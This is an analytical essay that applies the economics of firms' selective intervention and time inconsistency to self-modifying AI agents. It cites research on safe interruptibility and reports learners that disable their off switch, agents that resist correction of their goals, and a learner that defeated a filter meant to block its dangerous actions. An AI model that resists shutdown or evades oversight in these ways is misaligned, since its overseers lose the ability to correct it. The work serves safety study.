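# Whether a self-modifying agent can commit not to override its own subsystems

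## What is the selective intervention puzzle, and what is its counterpart inside an agent?

The selective intervention puzzle is a problem in the economics of organisation about what limits the size of firms. Selective intervention means leaving a unit alone except where stepping in yields a net gain. If the headquarters of a large firm could do that, the firm could buy any number of small firms and never do worse than they did separately, and it would sometimes do better. The puzzle is why small firms nevertheless stay separate. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the American economist Oliver Williamson argued that the scheme fails because it relies on promises that a firm cannot enforce, including its owners' promises to treat a division as fairly as a market would.

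A similar question arises for a single agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, if one of its parts can inspect, overrule and rewrite the others. The agent might do best if its parts worked as though independent and the controlling part intervened only where that helped. But it is far from obvious that an agent that can modify itself could make a binding promise to work this way.

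### The merger that should always pay

Ronald Coase posed the puzzle in 1937, before it had a name, when he asked why one big firm does not carry on all production. Frank Knight had already suggested that no single person could manage a business of indefinite size under uncertainty. Williamson replied that no single person has to, because when two firms merge, each decision can stay at the level best placed to make it, and only those where coordination is worthwhile have to move to the top. He rejected an earlier answer of his own for the same reason. In 1967 he had argued that messages lose content at every layer of a hierarchy, citing an experiment by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett in which eighteen people redrew an owl, each from the previous copy, and ended up with a recognisable cat. Such losses limit a firm only if all information has to travel up and all orders have to travel down,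 and a headquarters that leaves a division alone hardly needs messages from it.

To find out where the scheme fails, Williamson imagined a manufacturer buying a supplier from its owner-manager. The two agree on a price for the assets and a formula for the transfer price, which the rest of the firm will pay for the new supply division's product. The former owner stays on as manager and keeps whatever the division earns after costs, so the incentive to economise is as strong as before. The division operates as it did before the sale, except that when circumstances change, the manager must accept the manufacturer's decisions or be dismissed. On paper, this arrangement keeps all the advantages of a separate supplier and eliminates the haggling.

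In practice the manager now keeps the division's earnings without owning its machines, and so has reason to run them hard and leave the maintenance to a successor. The manufacturer can send inspectors, but inspection costs money that nobody had to spend while the supplier owned the equipment. This misuse of assets is one of the two main distortions in Williamson's account, and the other works against the manager. The manufacturer controls the books after the merger, and can shrink the division's earnings by lowering the transfer price or by charging the division with more of the firm's costs. A guarantee of continued employment doesn't protect the manager against this. An independent supplier could respond to bad terms by taking its equipment elsewhere, but the firm can reassign a division manager who objects and keep the equipment. Williamson advised suppliers in this position to bargain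 for a high price at the outset and to discount very heavily any promise of good earnings later.

Rewards for innovation also suffer, and he added that this can happen even if nobody cheats. If it is very costly for an owner to prove that the accounts are honest, managers will keep suspecting that they are not, and their incentive to innovate will weaken whatever the owner does. Fairness is a further problem, because a purchasing division that suggested a successful idea will ask for a share of the proceeds, and inside one firm it will probably get one. People who were once promoted for bargaining hard with the other firm are also now promoted for getting along with it.

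None of the promises behind the merger can be enforced without cost. Owners promise to set transfer prices and keep accounts responsibly, to reward innovation in full and to leave promotion prospects unchanged, while managers promise to take due care of the assets and to keep out of office politics. Firms tend to respond by paying managers salaries and supervising them, which removes much of the temptation on both sides to break these promises but also weakens incentives considerably. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) stated one of the buyer's promises in the form most relevant here, which is that the buyer will exercise authority always and only when it expects a net benefit. This promise is not self-enforcing, because the buyer can misreport which circumstances have arisen. An arbiter who knew everything that both sides knew and charged nothing would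 solve this problem, but firms have no such arbiter.

Williamson's evidence was a handful of cases that he called merely suggestive. In one, the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals late in 1980, agreed to run it as an independent subsidiary, and offered its oil explorers special pay. Settling the package took too long, and Tenneco's managers felt bound to apply one standard of pay to everybody. By October 1981 Houston had lost 34% of its management and 25% of its exploration staff. Independent producers were offering explorers a stake in the oil they found, so the departures cannot be attributed to a weak promise alone. Tenneco's headquarters also need not have acted in bad faith for this to happen.

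In *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (2006), Nicolai Foss thought that Williamson's two main distortions, worn-out machines and squeezed accounts, were not really about intervention. They are reasons why merging is costly. The promises about transfer prices, innovation and promotion come closer, because headquarters may break them by stepping in. The word "impossible", often used to describe the puzzle, also needs care, because an intervention that brings a net gain is possible by definition. *More on Selective Intervention* (2011), a later post on the same blog, Organizations and Markets, explains the conjecture that a firm cannot keep growing through such interventions, because problems of commitment and enforcement eventually use up the gains.

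Foss had a more basic objection, which was that Williamson's comparison of firms and markets assumes working courts. Williamson often wrote as if firms were worse than markets at keeping promises, since a third party can enforce a contract between two firms but nobody enforces a promise within one. Foss argued that where the rule of law is weak, firms may keep promises better than markets do, so such countries should have a lot of vertical integration, the joining of successive stages of production under one owner. The objection seems right, but it does not make the owner's promise any more credible. It means that an owner who sometimes breaks promises may still be preferable to a contract that courts may not enforce.

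### The owner stays in the game

Later economists built formal models of the problem but disagreed about what goes wrong. Jacques Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, found that their solutions share an assumption about the principal, the party that offers the contract. In the older theory, the principal writes the terms and withdraws, leaving only the other party with decisions to make. A principal who bought a supplier could then offer the same terms that an independent supplier would have faced and get the same behaviour. The merger would change nothing, so a model of that kind cannot solve the puzzle. Crémer argued that in all the solutions the principal "stays in the game" after the contract is signed, with moves still to make, and cannot commit to the ones that would reproduce the world without the merger. He worked through the main families of models, not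 the whole literature.

Grossman and Hart gave the first formal version in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They started from the fact that a contract can rarely list every use of an asset. The owner holds the "residual rights of control", which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves out. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants more. If the contract doesn't cover a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

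Their model has two periods. In the first, the managers of two firms each make an investment that no contract can describe, such as the effort of setting up a well-functioning business. In the second, circumstances become clear, the owner of each firm's assets has the right to decide how to use them, and the parties can bargain over a better use. Because both sides have the same information and nothing hinders bargaining, they always use the assets efficiently, given the investments already made. Ownership affects only how they split the gains. But the managers foresee the split when they invest, and a manager who has lost control of the assets can expect a smaller part of the return, and so has less reason to invest. The inefficiency therefore arises in the first period, before any owner has intervened.

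Grossman and Hart argued that the owner cannot make a binding promise to leave the manager's decisions alone, because that would mean signing away residual rights. These are by definition the powers that the parties could not specify in advance in enough detail for an enforceable contract.

Michael Riordan, in a 1990 essay that Crémer discusses, argued that the owner intervenes later by manipulating the accounts. He defines integration as a firm's control of its supplier's internal management systems. Such an owner has better information about the division but cannot commit to pay a very large reward for exceptional results, because manipulating the performance measure costs less than paying. In Riordan's deliberately simple model, the owner manipulates the measure whenever any payment is due. Riordan (2007), in *Vertical Integration*, later reconciled the argument with Grossman and Hart's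 by treating business information as another asset that an owner controls. He left open why a change of ownership should change who knows what. Grossman and Hart had assumed that it does not, since any audit that an employer can carry out on a subsidiary can also be carried out on a separate company.

Crémer held that even a benevolent principal faces this problem, so greed alone does not explain it. In a passage he quotes, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered organisations in which people waste effort trying to influence decisions at the top. Leaders could discourage this by adopting a policy of ignoring such attempts. But once the relevant information has come in and people lower down have taken irreversible steps, some interventions will be good for the organisation, and the leaders will want to make them. The policy is an instance of time inconsistency, in which a plan is best when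 made but no longer best when the planner must carry it out, although the goal is unchanged.

### From the firm to the agent

The puzzle can arise even when no firm has bought another. *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, a case study of a Danish manufacturer, treats it as a problem with managers' promises not to intervene in decisions they have delegated. This version is the easiest to apply to agents, because an agent's subsystems have usually been part of it from the start.

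Williamson and the economists who followed him were writing about firms, so applying the puzzle to agents is an inference by analogy. Headquarters corresponds to the centre, the part of an agent that can inspect, overrule and rewrite the other parts. A division corresponds to a subsystem, a part that makes some decisions or proposals of its own. Intervention corresponds to an override, in which the centre reverses a subsystem's decision or rewrites the subsystem to the same effect. An agent is self-modifying if it can change its own code, parameters or structure. The two distortions also have rough counterparts. A subsystem might run down memory or energy that other parts will need later, and a centre might adjust the score or budget by which it rates a subsystem, much as an owner adjusts the accounts.

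Under this mapping, Crémer's condition holds almost automatically, because a centre that can rewrite its parts at any time always remains a player in the game. Riordan's assumption about information, which is debatable for firms, is also easier to grant here, because the centre can inspect the subsystem directly. The analogy is weakest for the subordinate, because a manager who expects a smaller return puts in less effort, but whether a subsystem does anything similar depends on how it works.

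Two independent firms can take a dispute over a broken contract to court. When the dispute is between two stages of the same firm, the firm is, in Williamson's phrase, "its own final court of ultimate appeal". An agent resembles the firm rather than the market in this respect, because no court above the centre can review how it treats a subsystem. If anything, a subsystem is worse placed than a division, since it cannot resign as Houston's explorers could.

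The larger difference is that only the agent can rewrite its subordinate. An owner can reverse a manager's decision, cut the manager's pay or hire somebody else, but cannot directly edit what the manager wants or believes. A centre may be able to do that to a subsystem. A promise merely not to reverse decisions would then achieve very little, because the centre could keep the promise and still alter the subsystem so that it never made the unwelcome decision. The definition of an override therefore has to include rewriting. If the centre can give the subsystem the centre's own goal, it might not need to make a promise at all. The agent may also be able to edit its rules about itself, including a rule against overriding.

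The centre therefore lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can expect it to keep because breaking it will be impossible or unattractive when the time comes. Actual restraint is not enough if nobody believes in it. Peter Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, pointed to Blue Moon, a beer sold as a small local brew whose marketers tried hard to hide that the giant Molson Coors makes it. He inferred that customers do not believe a corporate parent can leave a small subsidiary alone. Customers may just like small brewers, so the example is weak evidence that they expect meddling, but it does show how a parent's reputation can hurt a subsidiary. Restraint also has a downside for the parent, because good behaviour by headquarters typically involves forgoing opportunities to create value, according to Judgment Calls' *More on Selective Intervention*, which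 summarises later game-theoretic work.

One thing that might make a centre's promise credible is a precommitment device, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or adds a penalty for taking it. Williamson's example was a firm that knows it will meddle and therefore refuses in advance any merger that offers only limited benefits. He compared this to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him to the mast before the Sirens could tempt him. For an agent that can rewrite itself, the credibility of the promise depends on the device's undo cost, which is the least the agent would have to give up to escape it.

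Another possibility is a relational contract, an agreement that no court enforces and that the parties keep because they would lose future cooperation by breaking it. Decision theorists offer a third, the updateless policy. An agent with such a policy follows the rule of action that is best according to the beliefs it held before receiving some piece of information, even if the information makes another act look better. Or the agent's designers might rely on an architectural boundary, which is built into the agent and prevents the centre from changing a given part.

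### A worked example

We can compare these remedies using a small numerical example. Suppose an agent has a centre and one subsystem, and the subsystem can work out a proposal, such as a plan of action. Doing so loses the subsystem 3.5, measured in whatever it is built to increase, perhaps because it uses computing time or another resource that the subsystem could have used elsewhere. The subsystem then gains 4 in the same units if the centre carries out the proposal and nothing if the centre overrides it, and it doesn't recover the 3.5 in either case.

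The proposal has a 0.8 probability of being good for the centre and a 0.2 probability of being bad. Carrying it out is worth +6 to the centre if it is good and −4 if it is bad, while overriding it leaves the centre with 0. The subsystem knows these numbers but has to decide whether to spend the 3.5 before it can find out whether the proposal is good. The centre finds out before it acts.

| What happens | Result for the subsystem | Result for the centre |
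|---|---|---|
| The subsystem makes no proposal | 0 | 0 |
| The centre carries out a good proposal | 4 − 3.5 = +0.5 | +6 |
| The centre carries out a bad proposal | 4 − 3.5 = +0.5 | −4 |
| The centre overrides the proposal, good or bad | −3.5 | 0 |

Before the subsystem uses any resources, the centre may announce that it will carry out whatever the subsystem proposes. At that stage nothing in the set-up holds the centre to the announcement, because it can still override the subsystem after seeing the case, or rewrite it.

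## Why would an agent whose goals never change break its promise?

Nothing yet forces the centre to do what it announced, but that does not explain why it would want to do otherwise. People often break promises because their goals have changed, but according to a well-known argument, a rational agent would not let its own goals change.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of an agent that loves books. If somebody tampered with it so that it wanted to burn books instead, it would spend its whole future working against its present goal. If the agent can foresee this, its present goal gives it a reason to protect that goal. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. The first is an odd goal that refers to the agent's own stored utility function, which encodes what the agent wants by scoring outcomes numerically. In the second, the utility function takes up so much memory that the agent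 benefits from deleting unused parts of it. In the third, which is more relevant here, an agent in a conflict may give itself a desire for retribution and show this to its opponent to make its threat credible.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophical paper, challenges the argument that agents have reason to keep their goals. It argues that abandoning a goal is not irrational, because an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. That may be right about what rationality forbids, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to abandon its goal if it compares its options by the goal it has when it chooses. There is a proof that agents of this kind keep their goals.

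### When self-modification is harmless

The proof is in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). At each step of its model, an agent acts, the environment returns a percept (what the agent observes), and the agent scores the history so far between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores over time, multiplying each by a constant factor below 1 for every step of delay. Part of each action selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each possible history. The agent can make any such modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real agent could do. Everitt and colleagues chose this deliberately, because if an agent does itself no harm when it can modify itself freely, it will also do itself no harm when its options are more limited.

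They then compared three ways in which such an agent might value the future.

| Type of agent | Which utility function scores the future? | Which policy does the agent expect to follow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | It wants to change its utility function |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | It is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
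| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will have by then | It makes only harmless modifications |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function assign the maximum value to every outcome. A hedonistic agent types the command because every later outcome will then get a perfect score. An ignorant agent might or might not type it, because it does not consider that the command would change its later moves. A realistic agent does not type it, because it foresees that its future self would stop caring which moves it played and would win fewer games.

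Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts does equally well by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless to the original goal if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. But if the designers specified that goal badly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

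Not every agent meets the conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that some common learning methods do not evaluate future scenarios by the current utility function, and that others, such as Q-learning, do not predict how a modification will change later behaviour. It adds that a learned utility function may itself favour modification. If the centre does meet the conditions, it will have the same goal when it has to keep its promise as it had when it made the promise.

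### The example solved backwards

We can predict what the centre will do by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision and working back. When the centre makes that last decision, the subsystem has already spent its 3.5. The centre carries out a good proposal because it gains 6, and overrides a bad one because it avoids losing 4. Its earlier announcement does not change either number.

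Before making a proposal, the subsystem can predict that the centre will carry out only the good ones, so its expected result from making one is 0.8 × 4 − 3.5 = −0.3. Doing nothing gives it 0, so it does nothing, and the centre gets 0 as well.

If the centre had been certain to keep its promise, the subsystem would have gained 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 by making a proposal. The centre would have received 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4.0 on average, after losses from bad proposals. It prefers this outcome to 0 at every stage, including when it would override.

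The centre makes no errors here and overrides only when doing so brings a net gain. This perfect selective intervention leaves the centre with no proposals to intervene in.

The result depends on the cost of a proposal. If it were below 3.2, the subsystem would make proposals despite the overrides and the centre would average 4.8, so a promise of restraint would lower that average by 0.8. If it were above 4, the subsystem would not make a proposal whatever the centre promised. Commitment therefore benefits the centre only when the cost is between 3.2 and 4. The argument also assumes that the subsystem responds to what it expects the centre to do, which not every subsystem will.

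### The same goal, a different best act

The centre's difficulty is an example of time inconsistency. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the classic statement of this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They imagined a government that has a fixed objective everybody accepts and correctly understands what its policies do. They showed that if such a government always chooses the policy that is best in the current situation, it will generally do worse by its own objective than if it followed a suitable rule.

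Patents are one of their examples. Once an inventor has developed a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, so a government that decided case by case would refuse protection. Inventors who foresaw this would have much less reason to invent. Like the 3.5 in the worked example, the inventor's work comes first, and the inventor cannot get it back.

In another of the paper's examples, the government's lack of commitment leads to too much activity instead of too little. A government would prefer that nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but if the houses were there, it would want to protect them with dams. People who know this build the houses, and the government then builds the dams.

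Kydland and Prescott located the problem in a term that drops out of the government's calculation. In their two-period version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and the objective S depends on all four. People expect π₂ before it happens, so it affects x₁. But a government that chooses π₂ in the second period takes x₁ as given, and considers only the direct effect of π₂ on S and its effect through x₂. The optimal plan also includes

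(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The first factor is how much the later policy influences the earlier decision, and the second is how much that decision affects the objective in total. Choosing afresh in the second period is optimal only if one of these factors is zero.

In the worked example, x₁ is the subsystem's decision whether to make a proposal, and π₂ is the centre's treatment of bad ones. Neither can change by small amounts, so a simple comparison replaces the derivatives. If the centre's rule changes from overriding bad proposals to carrying them out, the subsystem goes from making no proposal to making one, and this raises the centre's expected result from 0 to 4.0. Once the centre has a bad proposal in front of it, the subsystem has already decided, and the only effect left to consider is the 4 that an override would save. (An agent with an updateless policy would still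 take the earlier effect into account.)

The government in Kydland and Prescott's model considers the entire future whenever it chooses, so short-sightedness doesn't explain why it breaks its promise. But it cannot make its future self consider the effect of later policy on people's earlier decisions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) that current and future policymakers therefore have to count as separate players in a game. The centre that makes the announcement and the centre that receives the proposal are separate players in this sense, because although they have the same goal, only the first can still influence whether the subsystem makes a proposal.

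The Academy added that the problem does not come from a conflict between the government's objectives and its citizens'. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, considered this the surprising part, since it is easy to see why people complain about a greedy despot.

"Time inconsistency" can also refer to agents whose preferences change. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) deals with agents that weigh future rewards differently as time passes, and treats such an agent's future selves as opponents in a game, each maximising something different. Self-modification can help such agents. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) describes one that rewrites its utility function so that its future self will discount rewards as its present self would like. The centre in the worked example would gain nothing from this, because its earlier and later selves already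 value every outcome the same way.

### Why the proof does not protect the promise

Kydland and Prescott explained their result by the fact that people anticipate their government's policies, so the government is not playing "a game against nature", in which nothing responds to its plans. The proof by Everitt and colleagues concerns a game against nature, though they did not describe it that way. They assumed that the agent's percepts may depend on what it does in the world but not on how it has modified itself. They called this mainly a technical assumption, and it is reasonable if the environment cannot see or predict what goes on inside the agent. But the theorem does not cover a subsystem that decides whether to make a proposal by predicting the centre's policy, because that proposal is one of the centre's percepts.

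If proposals arrived regardless of the centre's policy, as the theorem requires, the centre would average 4.8 by overriding the bad ones and 4.0 by carrying out everything. A realistic centre would therefore refuse to turn itself into an agent that keeps the promise, since the change would lower its average by 0.8 as measured by its current goal. If the subsystem does respond to the centre's policy, the same change is worth 4.0 to the centre.

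In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) considered what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do when others respond in this way. In their example, the AGI promises Alice a reward if she plays Nice. Once she had done so, the AGI would gain nothing by paying her. Alice foresees this, so she plays Mean. The AGI would do better if it could visibly give itself a strong aversion to breaking its word. This applies Omohundro's third exception to a promise instead of a threat.

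An agent's present goal may therefore give it a good reason to change that goal, but an agent whose goals can never change cannot use this remedy. According to Miller and colleagues, the remedy requires that the agent care how others treat it and that they can at least partially observe its utility function. Others will also trust the change less if the agent could easily reverse it.

### Agents that make mistakes

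The centre has so far been a perfect reasoner. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, added four imperfections to the model that Everitt and colleagues had used. An agent might choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, have inaccurate beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily. They asked how much value each kind of agent could lose in the worst case, and whether self-modification would increase that loss.

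The loss can grow only with the first imperfection, the failure to choose the best action. Suppose the agent's choices at the start lose it at most ε in total value, measured from then. The agent multiplies value by a factor γ, below 1, per step of delay, so a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. It can therefore accept a modification that will lose it up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. This limit rises exponentially with t, until the agent may be losing everything it could still achieve. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, for example, the most it could achieve is 10, and the limit passes 10 at step 45, although the initial error was only 1% of that maximum.

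The other three imperfections also reduce the agent's performance, but no more than they would if it could not modify itself. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs or goals still optimises perfectly according to them and rejects any modification that looks harmful by that standard, so its original error persists but does not get worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues did not claim that every imperfect optimiser would deteriorate this badly. The growing loss also matters only to someone who cares about the later steps for their own sake, because the loss as discounted by the agent at the start never exceeds ε. A later survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), classes this work and that of Everitt and colleagues as conditional results, and warns that constraints verified for one version of a system may fail after a revision. *The Self-Improvement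 Problem* (2026) shows that a system's true score can also drop while its goals stay fixed, if it approves its modifications by a proxy that differs from its real objective.

The growing loss may give subsystems a second reason to distrust the centre, though Tětek and colleagues did not discuss promises. Even if the centre acquired a policy of restraint, an imperfect optimiser might later rewrite that policy by mistake. The risk would be greater for a subsystem whose work brings benefits only after many steps than for one whose work brings them at once. Eliminating such mistakes would not solve the original problem, because the centre in the worked example overrides without making any. Tětek and colleagues also kept the assumption that percepts do not depend on self-modification, so their agents never face a subsystem that anticipates what they will do.

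With such a subsystem, the centre can even benefit from poor judgement. Suppose it fails to recognise half of the bad proposals, and the subsystem knows this. The centre will then carry out nine proposals in ten, so the subsystem can expect 0.9 × 4 − 3.5 = +0.1 and making a proposal is worthwhile. The centre averages 4.8 − 0.4 = 4.4, whereas with perfect judgement it would get 0. But once the subsystem has made a proposal, better judgement would gain the centre another 0.4 on average, so a centre that can modify itself has a reason to improve its judgement before it looks at the proposal. A subsystem that expects this improvement will again make no proposal.

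## Which subsystems behave differently because they expect to be overridden?

The centre's promise matters only because the subsystem in the worked example stops making proposals when it expects too many overrides. Many subsystems would not react this way. A fixed routine, such as a program that plans a delivery route every morning, produces its next proposal whatever happened to the last one. A learner adjusts its behaviour to past rewards, so overrides affect it only if they change what it learns from those rewards. Other subsystems have a stake in the outcome and a model of the centre, and can predict whether the centre will override them before it has ever done so.

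A fixed routine keeps making proposals whatever the centre does, so the centre should override freely and collect its average of 4.8. The routine puts 3.5 into each proposal and gets back only 3.2 on average, but it doesn't change its behaviour in response to the loss.

### Learners that ignore overrides

A reinforcement learning program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines what such a program learns if a human operator keeps interrupting it. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it back in. The robot earns nothing when this happens, so it may learn to stay indoors, although the operator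 still thinks the outdoor work is more important.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learning agent that would eventually behave as if nobody would interrupt it again, so they treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy rather than an event in its environment. The agent's learning rule then determines what it learns from a forced action.

They compared two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the learner expects after taking action a in situation s. When a step brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, both rules move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

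- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the learner actually takes next

Q-learning calculates its target as if the learner will take the best action next, whether or not it can. In Sarsa, if an interruption forces a poor action, that action's low value lowers the estimate for the previous step.

Orseau and Armstrong show how much this can matter with a small example. A learner can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or earn 1 by moving to a second situation, where it earns another 1 unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions occur at least half the time in the second situation, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay and never again enters the second situation, where it could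 be interrupted. Q-learning still learns to move. Calculating Sarsa's target with an action drawn from the learner's own policy, instead of the forced action, fixes the problem.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite environment in which the learner can reach any situation from any other and keeps trying every action. The probability of interruption may approach 1 during learning but must stay below it, because a learner that is always interrupted at the same point may never find out what its own choice would have earned.

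We can apply this to the worked example, though Orseau and Armstrong wrote about human operators, not a centre inside an agent. Suppose the subsystem works out a plan in the first step and carries it out in the second, unless an override forces it to discard the plan. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning's estimate of the value of working out a plan is −3.5 + 4 = +0.5. If the centre discards every bad plan, Sarsa's estimate is −3.5 + 0.8 × 4 = −0.3. The Sarsa learner therefore stops making plans. The Q-learner continues, so the centre gets its 4.8, but the Q-learner loses 0.3 on average and its estimates never reflect the loss.

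This result depends on how the designers connect the two parts. If the subsystem can only submit proposals, and the centre's decision comes back as part of the environment, the rewards will reflect the overrides. Q-learning will then also arrive at −0.3 and stop.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any arrangement in which the executed action may differ from the chosen one. They found that a learning rule's response to overrides depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. Earlier researchers had suspected that the response depends on whether the rule learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt disproved this with a version of Sarsa that learns about its own policy and still ignores the modifications. Methods that search directly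 for the policy with the highest total reward take overrides fully into account, and may learn to avoid them by steering towards situations where overrides are rarer or by adopting a policy that looks acceptable to the overseer.

If a centre builds its subsystems to ignore overrides, they may also ignore damage to themselves. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, Q-learning left its off switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it. In another, the learner could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves would then be random. Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky, but Q-learning drank it because it also ignored this interference with its actions.

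Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could easily be made safe to interrupt. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) uses such a method to train a navigation system for uncrewed aircraft. In some training runs, a supervisor takes over at a random moment for a random length of time. During a takeover, the system still proposes an action at each step, but the supervisor's action replaces it. The training procedure leaves these steps out when it updates the part of the system that chooses actions. This precaution is sensible but not a guarantee, since Orseau and Armstrong warned that removing interrupted stretches from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

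A learner of any of these types responds to the overrides it has experienced, so an announcement by the centre has no effect on it. The centre would have to actually limit its overrides during training. Once training ended, the subsystem would be a fixed routine and the centre could override it freely. But if the subsystem could foresee this change, it would still expect to be overridden later, even if the centre had held back during training.

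### Less initiative

Economists who study organisations usually assume that subordinates can foresee what their superiors will do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but will often approve it if the subordinate knows more.

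In their model, a principal and an agent (here a subordinate person) both try to find out which of several projects is best. The agent succeeds with probability e and the principal with probability E, and each finds a higher probability more costly to achieve. A principal who succeeds chooses the project that the principal prefers. If only the agent succeeds, the agent recommends its own favourite, which is worth b to it, and the principal approves. The agent's expected result is

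E × βb + (1 − E) × e × b − g(e),

where β is the fraction of b that the agent can expect from the principal's favourite project, and g(e) is the cost of its effort. The first term does not depend on e, so the agent increases its effort only until the marginal cost g′(e) reaches (1 − E) × b. Its effort is useful to it only when the principal fails to find out. If the marginal cost were proportional to e, for example, raising E from a quarter to a half would reduce the agent's effort by a third.

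The principal therefore has to trade control against initiative. Aghion and Tirole argued that a principal can gain from being too busy to investigate, because the agent then has more reason to investigate. They added that urgent deadlines and a reputation for not interfering also encourage initiative. The centre of a self-modifying agent may be the opposite of a busy principal. If it can inspect its subsystems with almost no effort, E will be close to 1, and a subsystem of this kind will have almost no reason to make an effort itself.

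Knowing too much about the subordinate can have a similar effect. Crémer describes a model in which the agent works hard partly to show its quality. If the principal has direct information about that quality, it will recognise a good agent even after a bad result, so the agent has less to gain from effort.

A subordinate that expects to be overruled can also become less willing to share information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent with the right to decide always benefits from a better-informed principal, who may suggest something useful. A subordinate without that right benefits only if it expects more from the principal's choice than from its own chance of finding a project and getting it approved (β > e). If its interests differ enough from the principal's, it will withhold helpful information. A centre might avoid this problem by reading the subsystem's memory, if it can interpret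 what it reads.

Restraint does not always increase effort. Suppose the agent already knows of a project that suits it fairly well but harms the principal. If the agent is free to choose, it may pick that project instead of looking for a better one. Aghion and Tirole proposed excluding such a project in advance or letting the principal veto it. The centre in the worked example would face the same difficulty if its subsystem could submit a worthless plan without spending the 3.5, because a promise to carry out every plan would cover that one too.

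Aghion and Tirole also contrasted their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as cheating on taxes, and more checking improves behaviour. In their own model, overrides discourage effort because the principal's intervention makes honest work useless to the agent.

### Effort spent on persuasion

A subsystem that expects to be overridden might also keep working but devote some of its effort to changing the centre's mind. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) called the resulting losses influence costs. They include the time people spend trying to sway decisions, the bad decisions that result from distorted information, and what the organisation gives up to prevent both.

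Milgrom and Roberts use promotion as one example. An employer would like to motivate its workers by promising to promote the most productive one, but when it fills the job it will prefer the one whose training and credentials look best for the new role. Workers foresee this and shift effort from their current work to their credentials. The employer cannot solve the problem by ignoring all information from workers, because it needs some of that information to make good decisions. It also cannot always correct for bias. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the US Congress knows the military may slant its spending requests, but cannot separate rivalry and personal ambition from real concerns about security.

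Organisations can respond by giving up some discretion. Some universities make each school responsible for its own income and spending, so the schools have less to gain from lobbying the central administration. But money may then not reach the school that could use it best. Powell likewise finds, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, that rigid practices that otherwise seem inefficient can be the best response to influence activities.

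It is uncertain whether an agent's subsystems would behave like this, but they would not need human ambition to do so. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment in which a learner came to produce inputs that defeated a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. The filter was itself a learned program, so the case is fairly similar to that of a subsystem and a centre that can override it.

In the worked example, the centre can benefit from being deceived. Suppose the subsystem finds out that a proposal is bad only after working it out, and can then spend another 1 to make it look good. It will do so, because approval brings it 4. Before it starts, it can therefore expect 4 − 3.5 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.3, so it makes proposals. The centre carries them all out and averages 4.0, compared with 0 if it could detect every bad proposal. But if the subsystem had to spend only 3 to work out a proposal,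 it would make proposals even under perfect overriding, and the same deception would reduce the centre's average from 4.8 to 4.0.

### When intervention encourages effort

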